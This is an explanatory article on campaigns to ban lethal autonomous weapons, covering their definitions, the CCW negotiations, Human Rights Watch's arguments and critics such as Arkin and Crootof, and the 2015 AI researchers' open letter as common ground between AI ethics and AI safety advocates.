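# Campaigns to ban autonomous weapons as common ground between AI ethics and AI safety advocates

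## The weapons, the two groups of advocates and the forum

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Official texts often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons system", and campaigners say "killer robot". Human-rights and disarmament organisations have called for a treaty against such weapons since 2012, when they formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2015, people who mainly worry that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe began calling for one too, and thousands of AI researchers joined them. Governments have discussed a treaty at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014 but had not adopted one as of December 2026.

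### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A warship's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon. The crew switches it on when they expect an attack, and from then on the radar picks out incoming missiles and the gun fires at them without waiting for anyone's order. Hardly anybody wants to ban it. A small drone released over a town to find and attack people who match a stored profile, such as adults carrying rifles, would also be an autonomous weapon, and an anti-personnel one because its targets are people. The remotely piloted drones that many armed forces fly are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator selects the target and fires, even if the drone holds its course by itself.

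The ship's gun and the hunting drone go through the same steps, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, describes clearly in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and software compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. When something matches, the weapon strikes. The vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the strike, as the ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, and the person who activated the weapon does not know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

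None of those steps requires AI. A landmine fits them, with the pressure plate as the sensor and anything heavy enough as the profile, so the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a sensor finds a target such as a radar, and then dive on it. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in how they navigate, such as a remotely piloted drone with an autopilot, and weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen. If a pilot marks a truck and the drone's software steers the last few hundred metres after the enemy jams the radio link, the drone falls outside the definition. A drone that picked the truck itself would be included, though the two would look much the same from the ground.

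Apart from mines, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons in fairly restrained ways. According to the ICRC, the typical targets are missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator nearly always watches and can step in. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards more kinds of target, more AI in targeting, and swarms.

Governments agreed on a description of their own only on 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that an earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. That wording excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile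 battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording is looser and might cover any sensor or analysis program in a network that could contribute to a strike. It may also be too narrow in requiring loss of life, which could exclude a ship's gun that only shoots down missiles and normally kills nobody.

The advocates define autonomous weapons in similar ways. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without human input. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a US organisation that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks, wrote in a guide for diplomats that autonomous weapons do this "without human control". The definitions may differ for a ship's gun that fires without human input while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, because the officer arguably has control.

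The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets for a human to approve. Such a system might analyze drone video and intercepted calls and give an officer a list of suspected enemy positions. The ICRC treats these systems as a different military use of AI, with risks of their own. A system stays outside the definition even if the officer approves forty suggestions an hour without really checking any of them. This is one reason why campaigners ask for *meaningful* human control, by which they mean that a person has enough understanding, judgment and power to intervene that they can answer for each attack.

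### Who wants a ban

AI ethics advocates are most concerned with the harms AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety advocates are most concerned with the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, for instance because people lose control of it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a machine far more intelligent than people would do. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for long-standing inequalities in the data and the institutions around it.

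The two groups' reputation as rivals comes mainly from a fight over attention. Ethics advocates complain that talk of extinction draws money, talent and headlines away from people whom AI is already hurting. Others, mostly engineers, complain that calls for justice or inclusion can be hard to turn into changes to an actual model. The quarrel grew louder in 2023, after two much-publicised open letters about extreme risks from AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found that demands for the other side to stop talking came mostly from ethics advocates. Safety advocates seldom objected to ethics work, even if some thought it less important. Häggström, a mathematician, says openly that he sympathises with the safety side, so his account calls for some caution, but a study of research papers supports it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging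 the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model sort 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field, and checked the unusual cases by hand. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to reject the other side's framing outright.

In the same count, only 32 papers were openly confrontational and 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field, which suggests that the feud is smaller than its reputation. Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation in co-authorship. In their set of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, though they sorted the papers by keywords and so probably misclassified some borderline work. Research papers differ from campaigns, and people do most of their quarrelling elsewhere, but the two fields usually seem to ignore each other. It is also unclear whether attention to one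 side harms the other. In two preliminary studies from 2023 that Häggström cites, Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters, and Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

Autonomous weapons fit poorly into the common division between AI ethics as "near-term" and AI safety as "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) gives them as a standard example of a near-term issue, alongside data privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. On the safety side, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda behind the Future of Life Institute's first open letter, also puts them under short-term priorities, in a part on law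 and ethics. It keeps the long-term priorities for AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. By that division, the weapons were an issue for ethics advocates, yet the Future of Life Institute did more than anyone to organise AI researchers against them, with a second open letter in 2015 and a pledge in 2018.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that "long-term" conflates four claims about an AI issue: that it involves much more advanced AI, that its effects reach far into the future, that those effects are uncertain, and that they are extreme in scale. Autonomous weapons fit some of these descriptions but not others. The capability exists already, and has existed in crude form since the landmine. The harm to a farmer whom a sensor mistakes for a soldier is immediate and easy to understand. But Russell and colleagues also asked whether such weapons might set off accidental wars or become the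 favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. Those harms are more speculative and could be very large, yet they don't require a superintelligent machine. People who rank problems by how certain they are may therefore share a concern about these weapons with people who rank problems by how bad they could get. Häggström proposed dropping the term "long-term" as misleading, because by 2024 many leading experts thought that AI able to rival humanity might arrive within the decade.

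The organisations that started the campaign come from humanitarian disarmament, a movement that tries to ban or restrict weapons because of what they do to people, rather than from AI ethics or AI safety. Their model is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had earlier helped to found the landmine campaign. These organisations see a killer robot primarily as a weapon, and whether it contains AI is secondary. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that within about two months the same community had meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, on cluster munitions in Laos and on a range of arms in New York.

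Disarmament campaigners share some concerns with AI ethics researchers. The list of issues that appears alongside Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* includes racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's name for technology that reduces the value of human beings. But disarmament campaigners work by lobbying foreign ministries for treaties, and they would object to the hunting drone even if it made no biased mistakes.

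### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, and the debate centers on three of its duties. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering. They must keep harm proportionate, so they cannot attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must also take precautions by checking the target, choosing the means that endanger civilians least, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties require judgment about a particular situation, which the user of an autonomous weapon has to exercise at activation for every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active. The ICRC thinks this can be done, within strict limits, when the targets are things like enemy submarines,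 which do not stop being military objects from one minute to the next. It thinks the task is difficult if not impossible when the targets are people, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds by collapsing or giving up, and governments disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, along with any whose effects the user cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Governments differ over how much of this the existing duties already require.

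They have argued about it mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or hit civilians indiscriminately. Its working rules are in its protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them, according to Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. Each protocol is a legally binding annex on one kind of weapon. There are five, and any party may propose another, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Campaigners often cite the fourth, which banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. The convention has 128 parties, of which 111 have accepted the laser ban, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Since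 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegates, has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Its latest task, as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty, and any one party could block the result. The parties' review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

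An AI ethics advocate, an AI safety advocate and a veteran of the landmine campaign would probably all ban drones that hunt people, but it is harder to say whether they agree on much else. Would a ban on anti-personnel weapons satisfy someone who fears that two countries' automated missile batteries will start a war by accident? Did the safety advocates bring the campaign something it lacked, or did their more alarming scenarios damage its credibility with the governments it had to persuade? Why has a forum that once banned a weapon in advance not done so since?

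## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the human-rights case

A few academics worried about autonomous weapons for some years before any large human-rights organisation did. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The next year, according to the blog Duck of Minerva, the group proposed a norm against the weapons at a meeting in Berlin. Its members wrote papers and talked to journalists, without much effect. Sharkey complained that most of the time it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

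On 19 October 2012, ICRAC and six other organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* names the others: Human Rights Watch, the British weapons-policy group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, and the Pugwash Conferences, which work against weapons of mass destruction. Several of the leaders had worked on earlier campaigns against weapons. Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign against landmines, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions.

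A month later, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic. It set out most of the arguments the campaign has used since. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the policy as a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons for up to ten years, though one that senior officials could waive.

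The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on the development, production, and use" of what it called fully autonomous weapons. In May, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria, and 20 governments spoke about the subject at the Human Rights Council. Only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban. In November, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following year.

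By then the campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries. It had more than 130 in 60 countries by October 2019, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), and now has more than 300 in over 75, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Amnesty International, a Buddhist association and Privacy International have since joined the steering committee. Privacy International investigates government surveillance, and AI ethics advocates would consider it part of their movement. No organisation on the committee works mainly on catastrophic risk from AI.

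### The landmine method and the laser precedent

Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* describes the method the campaign adopted from the landmine campaigners. A wide coalition of organisations raises the alarm about a weapon and finds a core group of small and medium-sized governments willing to lead. Together they push for a complete ban, on the theory that a simple rule is easier to enforce and stigmatises the weapon, which may restrain even governments that never sign. The campaigners distrusted partial rules because of their experience with cluster munitions. Armies fired these into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, though defenders of the weapons used to argue that they could lawfully be fired at a lone military target in an empty desert.

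But unlike the landmine campaigners, the campaign against killer robots had no victims to point to in 2012. It therefore needed an example of governments giving up a weapon before anyone had used it, and found one in the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes how that ban came about. The ICRC held four meetings of experts on the lasers between 1989 and 1991, and later ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It warned that the lasers would cost no more than a rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Participants in the meetings also pointed out that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the lasers. The United States had already invested in the technology, but it accepted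 the ban once it was sure it could keep lasers for aiming and range-finding, and nobody has used a blinding laser in war since.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof answered within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), which lists twelve conditions that have made weapon bans more likely to succeed. For instance, bans are more likely to succeed when the weapon is not very effective, when armies have another way to do the same job, and when others can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions. Armies that gave them up could still use lasers to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or even kill them, and they knew exactly what they were giving up. In Crootof's judgment, autonomous weapons clearly meet only one condition, an active civil society. They resemble crossbows and submarines, which people also tried to ban.

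Human Rights Watch had already acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have changed warfare very much, whereas autonomous weapons might transform it, and concluded that a ban was all the more urgent. As Crootof noted, this is a reason to want a ban but doesn't show whether governments will accept one. If anything, armed forces are least willing to give up weapons that transform warfare. The laser protocol shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance, but it is weak evidence that the CCW will ban autonomous weapons.

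### Judgment, and Arkin's objection

*Losing Humanity* describes a hypothetical case in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, and holds fire. A machine might detect one person running towards it and two armed people. Telling fighters from civilians often depends on guessing what people intend, and Human Rights Watch argued that software could not do this because it cannot relate to people.

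Proportionality looked even harder for a machine to judge. An autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city would have to track passing cars and notice if a school bus turns into the street. It would also have to decide how many civilian deaths killing the leader would justify, and the answer may change from one week of the war to the next. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, and nobody has reduced that standard to a formula.

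Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, thought the campaigners were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers get frightened, exhausted and angry, and some take revenge. A robot has none of these problems, and because it is expendable, it need not shoot first to protect itself. Arkin did not claim in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots would be flawless. If they merely broke the law less often than people do, fewer civilians would die, and he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that there might then even be a "moral imperative" to use them. He also accused Human Rights Watch of inconsistency because it had taken a different position on precision-guided munitions in cities, yet wanted to ban lethal robots before research had shown whether they would protect civilians better.

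The campaign has several replies, of uneven strength. One is that emotions also save lives. If a child points a gun at a robot, the robot may lawfully shoot, whereas a soldier might think of their own children and look for another way out. That is surely true of some soldiers, but the same emotions can drive others to burn down a village, and Human Rights Watch itself concedes that Arkin's side has a point here. Neither side has settled the empirical question of which effect is larger.

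Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch gave a better reply, about timing, at the London conference. He said that governments in an arms race would not wait decades for good enough AI, and would add crude software to the weapons they already had, so although Arkin's robot might one day exist, worse ones would come first. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which answers sixteen objections to a ban, adds a precautionary argument. It argues that governments should act before they know whether the technical problems can be solved, because nobody can prove it either way and armed forces rarely give up a weapon once they have paid for it.

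Precaution is an argument for not building the weapons yet, and it weakens as the software improves. The campaign's most confident statements about what machines cannot understand date from 2012 to 2016. Campaigners saw early that better software could undercut their case. At the London conference, one workshop asked what they should say if the weapons turned out to protect civilians. Nash, reporting from another workshop, said campaigners did not always have a "slam-dunk" answer to the critics. Asaro's workshop concluded that they would do better to talk about rights than to argue over which side would kill fewer people.

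### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an autonomous weapon does attack the mother and her children. Someone should answer for it, both to deter further attacks and to give the victims' families justice. Human Rights Watch considered who that could be and rejected every candidate. The commander ordered no attack on civilians. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing, but a machine has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime. Punishing the robot itself would satisfy nobody. The programmers could not foresee every choice the weapon would make. Sparrow had argued before the campaign existed that a really autonomous system may do things its makers neither predicted nor encouraged.

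Suing for damages would be hard too. Human Rights Watch points out that governments are largely immune from lawsuits over how they fight, and that US law protects contractors who build a weapon to the government's specifications.

Some lawyers deny that there is an accountability gap. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, argue that a human can be responsible for what a weapon does without controlling each engagement, because a commander decides to send it and must judge beforehand whether it can operate lawfully in that place. Human Rights Watch agrees that a commander who uses such a weapon recklessly, or in order to kill civilians, would be guilty under existing law. That leaves cases where everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something terrible. Ordinary missiles also go astray, and there may be no criminal to punish when they do. The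 campaign replies that an autonomous weapon can select the wrong target rather than simply miss the right one, so its failures would be more common and harder to foresee.

Legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman object that even a real accountability gap would be a poor reason for a ban. If the machines reduced the harm of war, they think it would be a mistake to give that up just so there is always a human to blame. Human Rights Watch replies that accountability is a legal duty with practical effects, because people who expect punishment take more care. This seems right, but it supports a stricter liability rule at least as well as it supports a ban. A government could make commanders answer for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Some officers apparently expect that already. Sharkey said military commanders had told him they didn't want the weapons because they would be the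 ones held accountable.

### Dignity and target profiles

The dignity argument applies even when the target is an enemy soldier whom it is legal to kill. According to this argument, taking a life is so serious a decision that whoever makes it should be able to understand what a life is worth. A machine can't, so it treats the person it kills as an object to be processed. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over humans. Goose predicted in London that this argument would be the decisive one, because most people feel a sort of "ugh" at the idea of machines killing people before they have heard any reasons against it.

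Critics reply that the law of war is about who gets killed and how, and that a soldier is no better off being killed by a person than by a machine. An artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either. The campaign would say that a person chose where to aim the shell. But a person also chose where to release the drone, for how long, and what it should look for. The two sides therefore disagree about how specific the human decision has to be. The campaign wants a person to decide on each attack, while its critics think it is enough for a person to decide on the whole mission.

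The campaign relies on the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899, to give its moral argument legal force. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cites surveys as evidence of that conscience. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56% opposed developing and using the weapons, and the most common reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 68% of those with an opinion were opposed, and active-duty military personnel were among the strongest objectors. Even a survey that Arkin helped to run found that more than half of the participants thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life. These results show unease, though people might answer differently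 about a weapon with a record of sparing civilians.

The argument about discrimination came later. The 2013 launch statement mentions neither race nor gender. Stop Killer Robots now says that technology should not reduce people "to stereotypes, labels or just a pattern of 1's and 0's", and it wants to challenge inequalities that technology reproduces or makes worse. An autonomous weapon has to work from a target profile, and no sensor can detect that someone is a combatant. Sensors can only detect signs such as a man's age, his style of clothing, his way of walking, or a long object in his hands. If a profile were built on such signs, young men from the local ethnic group would be at greater risk than foreign aid workers, and a man with a crutch might be mistaken for a man with a rifle. The campaign also worries about police and border guards using such weapons outside war.

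The campaign argues that sorting people into targets by their measurements is wrong even when the sorting is correct, which turns its argument about discrimination into one about dignity. This is its reply to the objection that soldiers profile people too, often badly, and that engineers can measure and correct a machine's bias more easily than a frightened young soldier's. As far as errors go, this objection is good.

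### A perfectly accurate weapon

Some objections would apply even to a drone that attacked only people it could lawfully attack and never caused excessive harm to anyone else. The argument about judgment would not apply, and the accountability argument would hardly apply, because there would be no unlawful killings to answer for. There would also be no biased errors. But the objection to killing people by profile would remain, as would the whole dignity argument, which never depended on accuracy. Wareham (2018), writing as the campaign's coordinator, says that "no technological improvements" can solve the problem of delegating the decision to kill to a machine.

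The campaign's political arguments would also hold even if autonomous weapons complied perfectly with the law of war. If leaders can fight without losing soldiers, they may go to war more readily, and civilians on the other side will bear more of the harm. If one country deploys the weapons, its rivals will want their own. Nobody knows how the programs controlling two sides' swarms will interact when they meet, and Sharkey warned in London that they might start a conflict by accident.

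Dictators are a harder case because they are unlikely to buy weapons designed to obey the law. Even loyal troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but a machine would not refuse. Human Rights Watch quotes the AI researchers' 2015 open letter, which warns that autonomous weapons would be ideal for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". Better sensors would increase this danger, because a weapon that could reliably tell one group from another would do such killing more efficiently.

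### From a total ban to prohibitions and restrictions

For its first six years the campaign asked for a ban and rejected regulation. In 2016 Human Rights Watch argued that only an absolute ban would be enough. It said that rules allowing the weapons in some places or for some purposes would leave them in arsenals, where commanders would be tempted to misuse them, and that outsiders would have to investigate every use. In 2018 it still held that such regulations "would not suffice", and in September 2019 its *'Killer Robots:' Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) still called for a pre-emptive ban.

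Two months later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a different design. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) proposed a treaty to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on it, the treaty would have three main parts. Governments would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control. They would prohibit certain weapons that select and attack targets and that by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems. They would also take on "positive obligations" (things they must do) to keep control over all other weapons that select and attack targets. The campaign now describes its aim as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, a design diplomats call a two-tier approach.

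The new demand would prohibit less than the old one but cover more weapons. The original ban applied only to "fully" autonomous weapons, those without meaningful human control. Campaigners classed a warship's missile defences as automatic, and so outside the ban, because they follow a fixed routine in a predictable setting. Under the 2019 design, the treaty would cover these defences, but a navy could keep them if they met the conditions for human control.

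The missile defences probably explain much of the change. At one of the London workshops in 2013, members had already found that they accepted weapons that shoot down missiles by themselves, but could not say where on the scale of autonomy to draw the line. They also feared that drawing any line would seem to approve everything on the permitted side. Crootof, an outsider, likewise complained that nobody had agreed on what separated "fully" autonomous weapons from those already in service. A two-tier treaty makes that boundary less important because weapons that are not prohibited still have to meet the restrictions.

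Diplomacy must have pushed in the same direction. Only 22 countries had endorsed a ban by early 2018, and the governments investing most in autonomy were not enthusiastic. Crootof had predicted in 2015 that states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them. A government that relies on automatic air defences could hardly sign a treaty that might outlaw them, but it could sign one that restricts them. The drawback is that the campaign's own objections from 2016 now apply to half of its proposal. Somebody will have to check whether a permitted weapon was under meaningful control on a particular day, and commanders will still be tempted to stretch the rules.

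Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful" control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) prefers "control" to "judgment" or "intervention", which it thinks give humans a weaker role. It divides control into three components. Roughly, the decision-making component covers what the operator understands, the technological component covers how predictable the weapon is and whether a person can stop it, and the operational component covers where and for how long it operates.

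### The campaign and catastrophic risk

The phrase "killer robots" comes from science fiction. Participants in the London workshop on communications liked the name because it got attention, and noted that everyone could already picture one. But the campaign has worked hard to keep science fiction out of its arguments. At the launch, Sharkey explained that the weapons were directed by computers and were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Campaigners parked a robot outside Parliament for the launch, but afterwards they avoided pictures of humanoid machines.

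Wareham wrote about this in 2018, after speaking on a panel about AI and war at the Munich Security Conference. The organisers had opened the event with Sophia, a humanoid show robot that recited scripted answers and told the audience it was not a killer robot. Wareham thought that Sophia's makers had built it to give a false impression of intelligence. She also criticised a growing tendency to hype AI progress in China, Russia and the United States as an arms race, which she said might distort those countries' policies. She urged people to concentrate instead on the imminent concern of regulating autonomy in weapons, which she called a "complex, challenging, but achievable task".

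In the article, Wareham favors immediate problems that a treaty could solve, and suspects that dramatic talk about AI makes such a treaty harder to get. The article is not an attack on AI safety advocates, as it mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The complaint about arms-race talk is a little awkward, because the campaign itself had been warning of a "robotic arms race" since 2013. Wareham may have meant that warning of a race in order to prevent it is different from announcing that it has begun.

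The article also includes thousands of AI experts among the supporters of a ban. Most of them had signed the 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that did worry about extinction.

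## The 2015 open letter from AI researchers

The letter goes back to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, to ask him to support its new campaign. Russell (2022) recalls being puzzled, because the organisation had spent four decades investigating atrocities that humans commit. He suggested starting with a professional code barring computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

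In April 2015 Russell addressed the CCW's governments in Geneva. Human Rights Watch and other arms-control advocates were saying that autonomous weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years, while Russell's robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". Russell doubted that moral appeals would move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest, arguing that cheap autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction and make even powerful countries less safe. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela loved the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell and his allies concluded that they needed more than presentations.

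The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, recalled in an NZ Herald interview that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had asked him to help circulate it. The institute hosted the text and verified the signatures, and Walsh dealt with the press, according to the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) complained that readers could not tell the drafters from the signatories, and tensions in the text made them suspect some negotiation. Russell and Walsh presented the letter at a press conference in Buenos Aires, where the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence opened on 28 July 2015.

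### The argument, step by step

The 437-word letter begins by defining autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Ganascia and colleagues traced the definition to the Pentagon's 2012 policy and noticed that the letter's drafters had shortened it. The Pentagon's version explicitly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, while the letter leaves their status open.

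The letter then claims that such weapons are feasible within "years, not decades". Ganascia and colleagues thought this far from obvious. Recognition software could match large objects such as tanks and radars against stored signatures, but it could not assess whether civilians were nearby, and they did not see how anyone could train it to tell child soldiers from children playing at war. They were probably right about the difficulty, but the letter's claim did not depend on solving it, since someone willing to kill the wrong people can use much cruder criteria. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report on Turkish-made Kargu drones that hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. If the drones were operating autonomously, as Russell takes the report to mean, the forecast came true within five years.

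The letter says that replacing soldiers with machines may save lives on the owner's side but may also make it easier to go to war, and it does not try to settle which matters more. Its main concern is whether the world lets a global AI arms race begin. It says a race is virtually inevitable if any major military power pushes ahead. This argument requires only that everyone would be worse off once everyone had the weapons, so it would apply even if robots were no worse than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians.

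The drafters expect autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Armed quadcopters, unlike nuclear bombs, don't need rare and expensive materials, so armies could mass-produce them and some would reach the black market. Ganascia and colleagues saw a contradiction, because weapons that only a major power can develop will not soon be cheap enough for everyone. Nuclear weapons, for example, set off an arms race but stayed in a few countries' hands. This objection seems weak, because software is expensive to develop but not to copy. The critics partly concede the point, allowing that others might easily replicate some of the weapons. They also accept that cheap weapons would give the major powers a strong incentive to stay a step ahead, which more or less describes an arms race.

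The letter lists terrorists, dictators who want to control their own people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing as likely buyers. Ganascia and colleagues doubted that people who fight dirty wars care much about precision. Many don't, but a militia that wants to drive one group out of a mixed town has to tell its victims from its supporters. All of these buyers would be using the weapon as intended. In the Human Rights Watch case of the children with toy guns, the machine kills by mistake, whereas the researchers mainly feared people who would send it to kill children on purpose. Russell came to think the campaign's focus on accidents had been a strategic error.

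In the letter's third paragraph, the drafters write that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and that most AI researchers likewise do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would cost society the benefits of AI. This is a rather flattering account of the history. Ganascia and colleagues point out that German and French chemists developed the gases of the First World War, and they credit the later bans to public horror rather than to scientists. One researcher who refused to sign wrote in The Conversation that war had tarnished AI from the start, since Alan Turing did his early work for military intelligence. Still, the comparison has some basis. Russell notes that American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966 to warn that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination,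 and that the United States renounced them three years later.

In the last sentence the signatories ask for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They took "meaningful human control" from the humanitarian campaign, where it was the main concept. Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, had coined the phrase in 2013. In July 2015, about four weeks before the letter came out, the Future of Life Institute approved a $104,000 grant for the political scientist Heather Roff to work out with Article 36 what the phrase meant. The money came from Elon Musk's $10 million donation for AI safety research, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*.

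The letter called for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons, while the campaign at the time wanted a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The researcher who refused to sign guessed that the letter asked for less because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent billions on defensive systems and would never support a ban on them.

The word "offensive" is a poor way to separate the weapons people fear from the ones they accept. Russell and Walsh gave the same example of a killer robot that already existed, a sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North. In automatic mode, it can track and shoot a person from two miles away without human approval. Most people would consider a gun that guards a border defensive, so the ban in the letter might well have permitted it. The ICRC now favours a distinction between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects, which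 would prohibit the sentry gun but allow the ship's gun. Walsh himself dropped the qualifier in the 2019 interview, where he remembered the letter as a call to ban "all autonomous robotic weapons".

### Reasons the signatories did not have to share

The letter omits the campaign's dignity argument, that no machine should decide to take a human life, as well as distinction, proportionality and the accountability gap. The researcher who refused to sign listed all of these omissions. The letter also does not mention superintelligence or machines that escape human control and turn on humanity, although the Future of Life Institute had published a letter in January that did touch on existential threats. Signing therefore did not require a landmine campaigner to believe that AI might cause human extinction, or someone worried about extinction to believe that being killed by an algorithm is worse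 than being killed by artillery.

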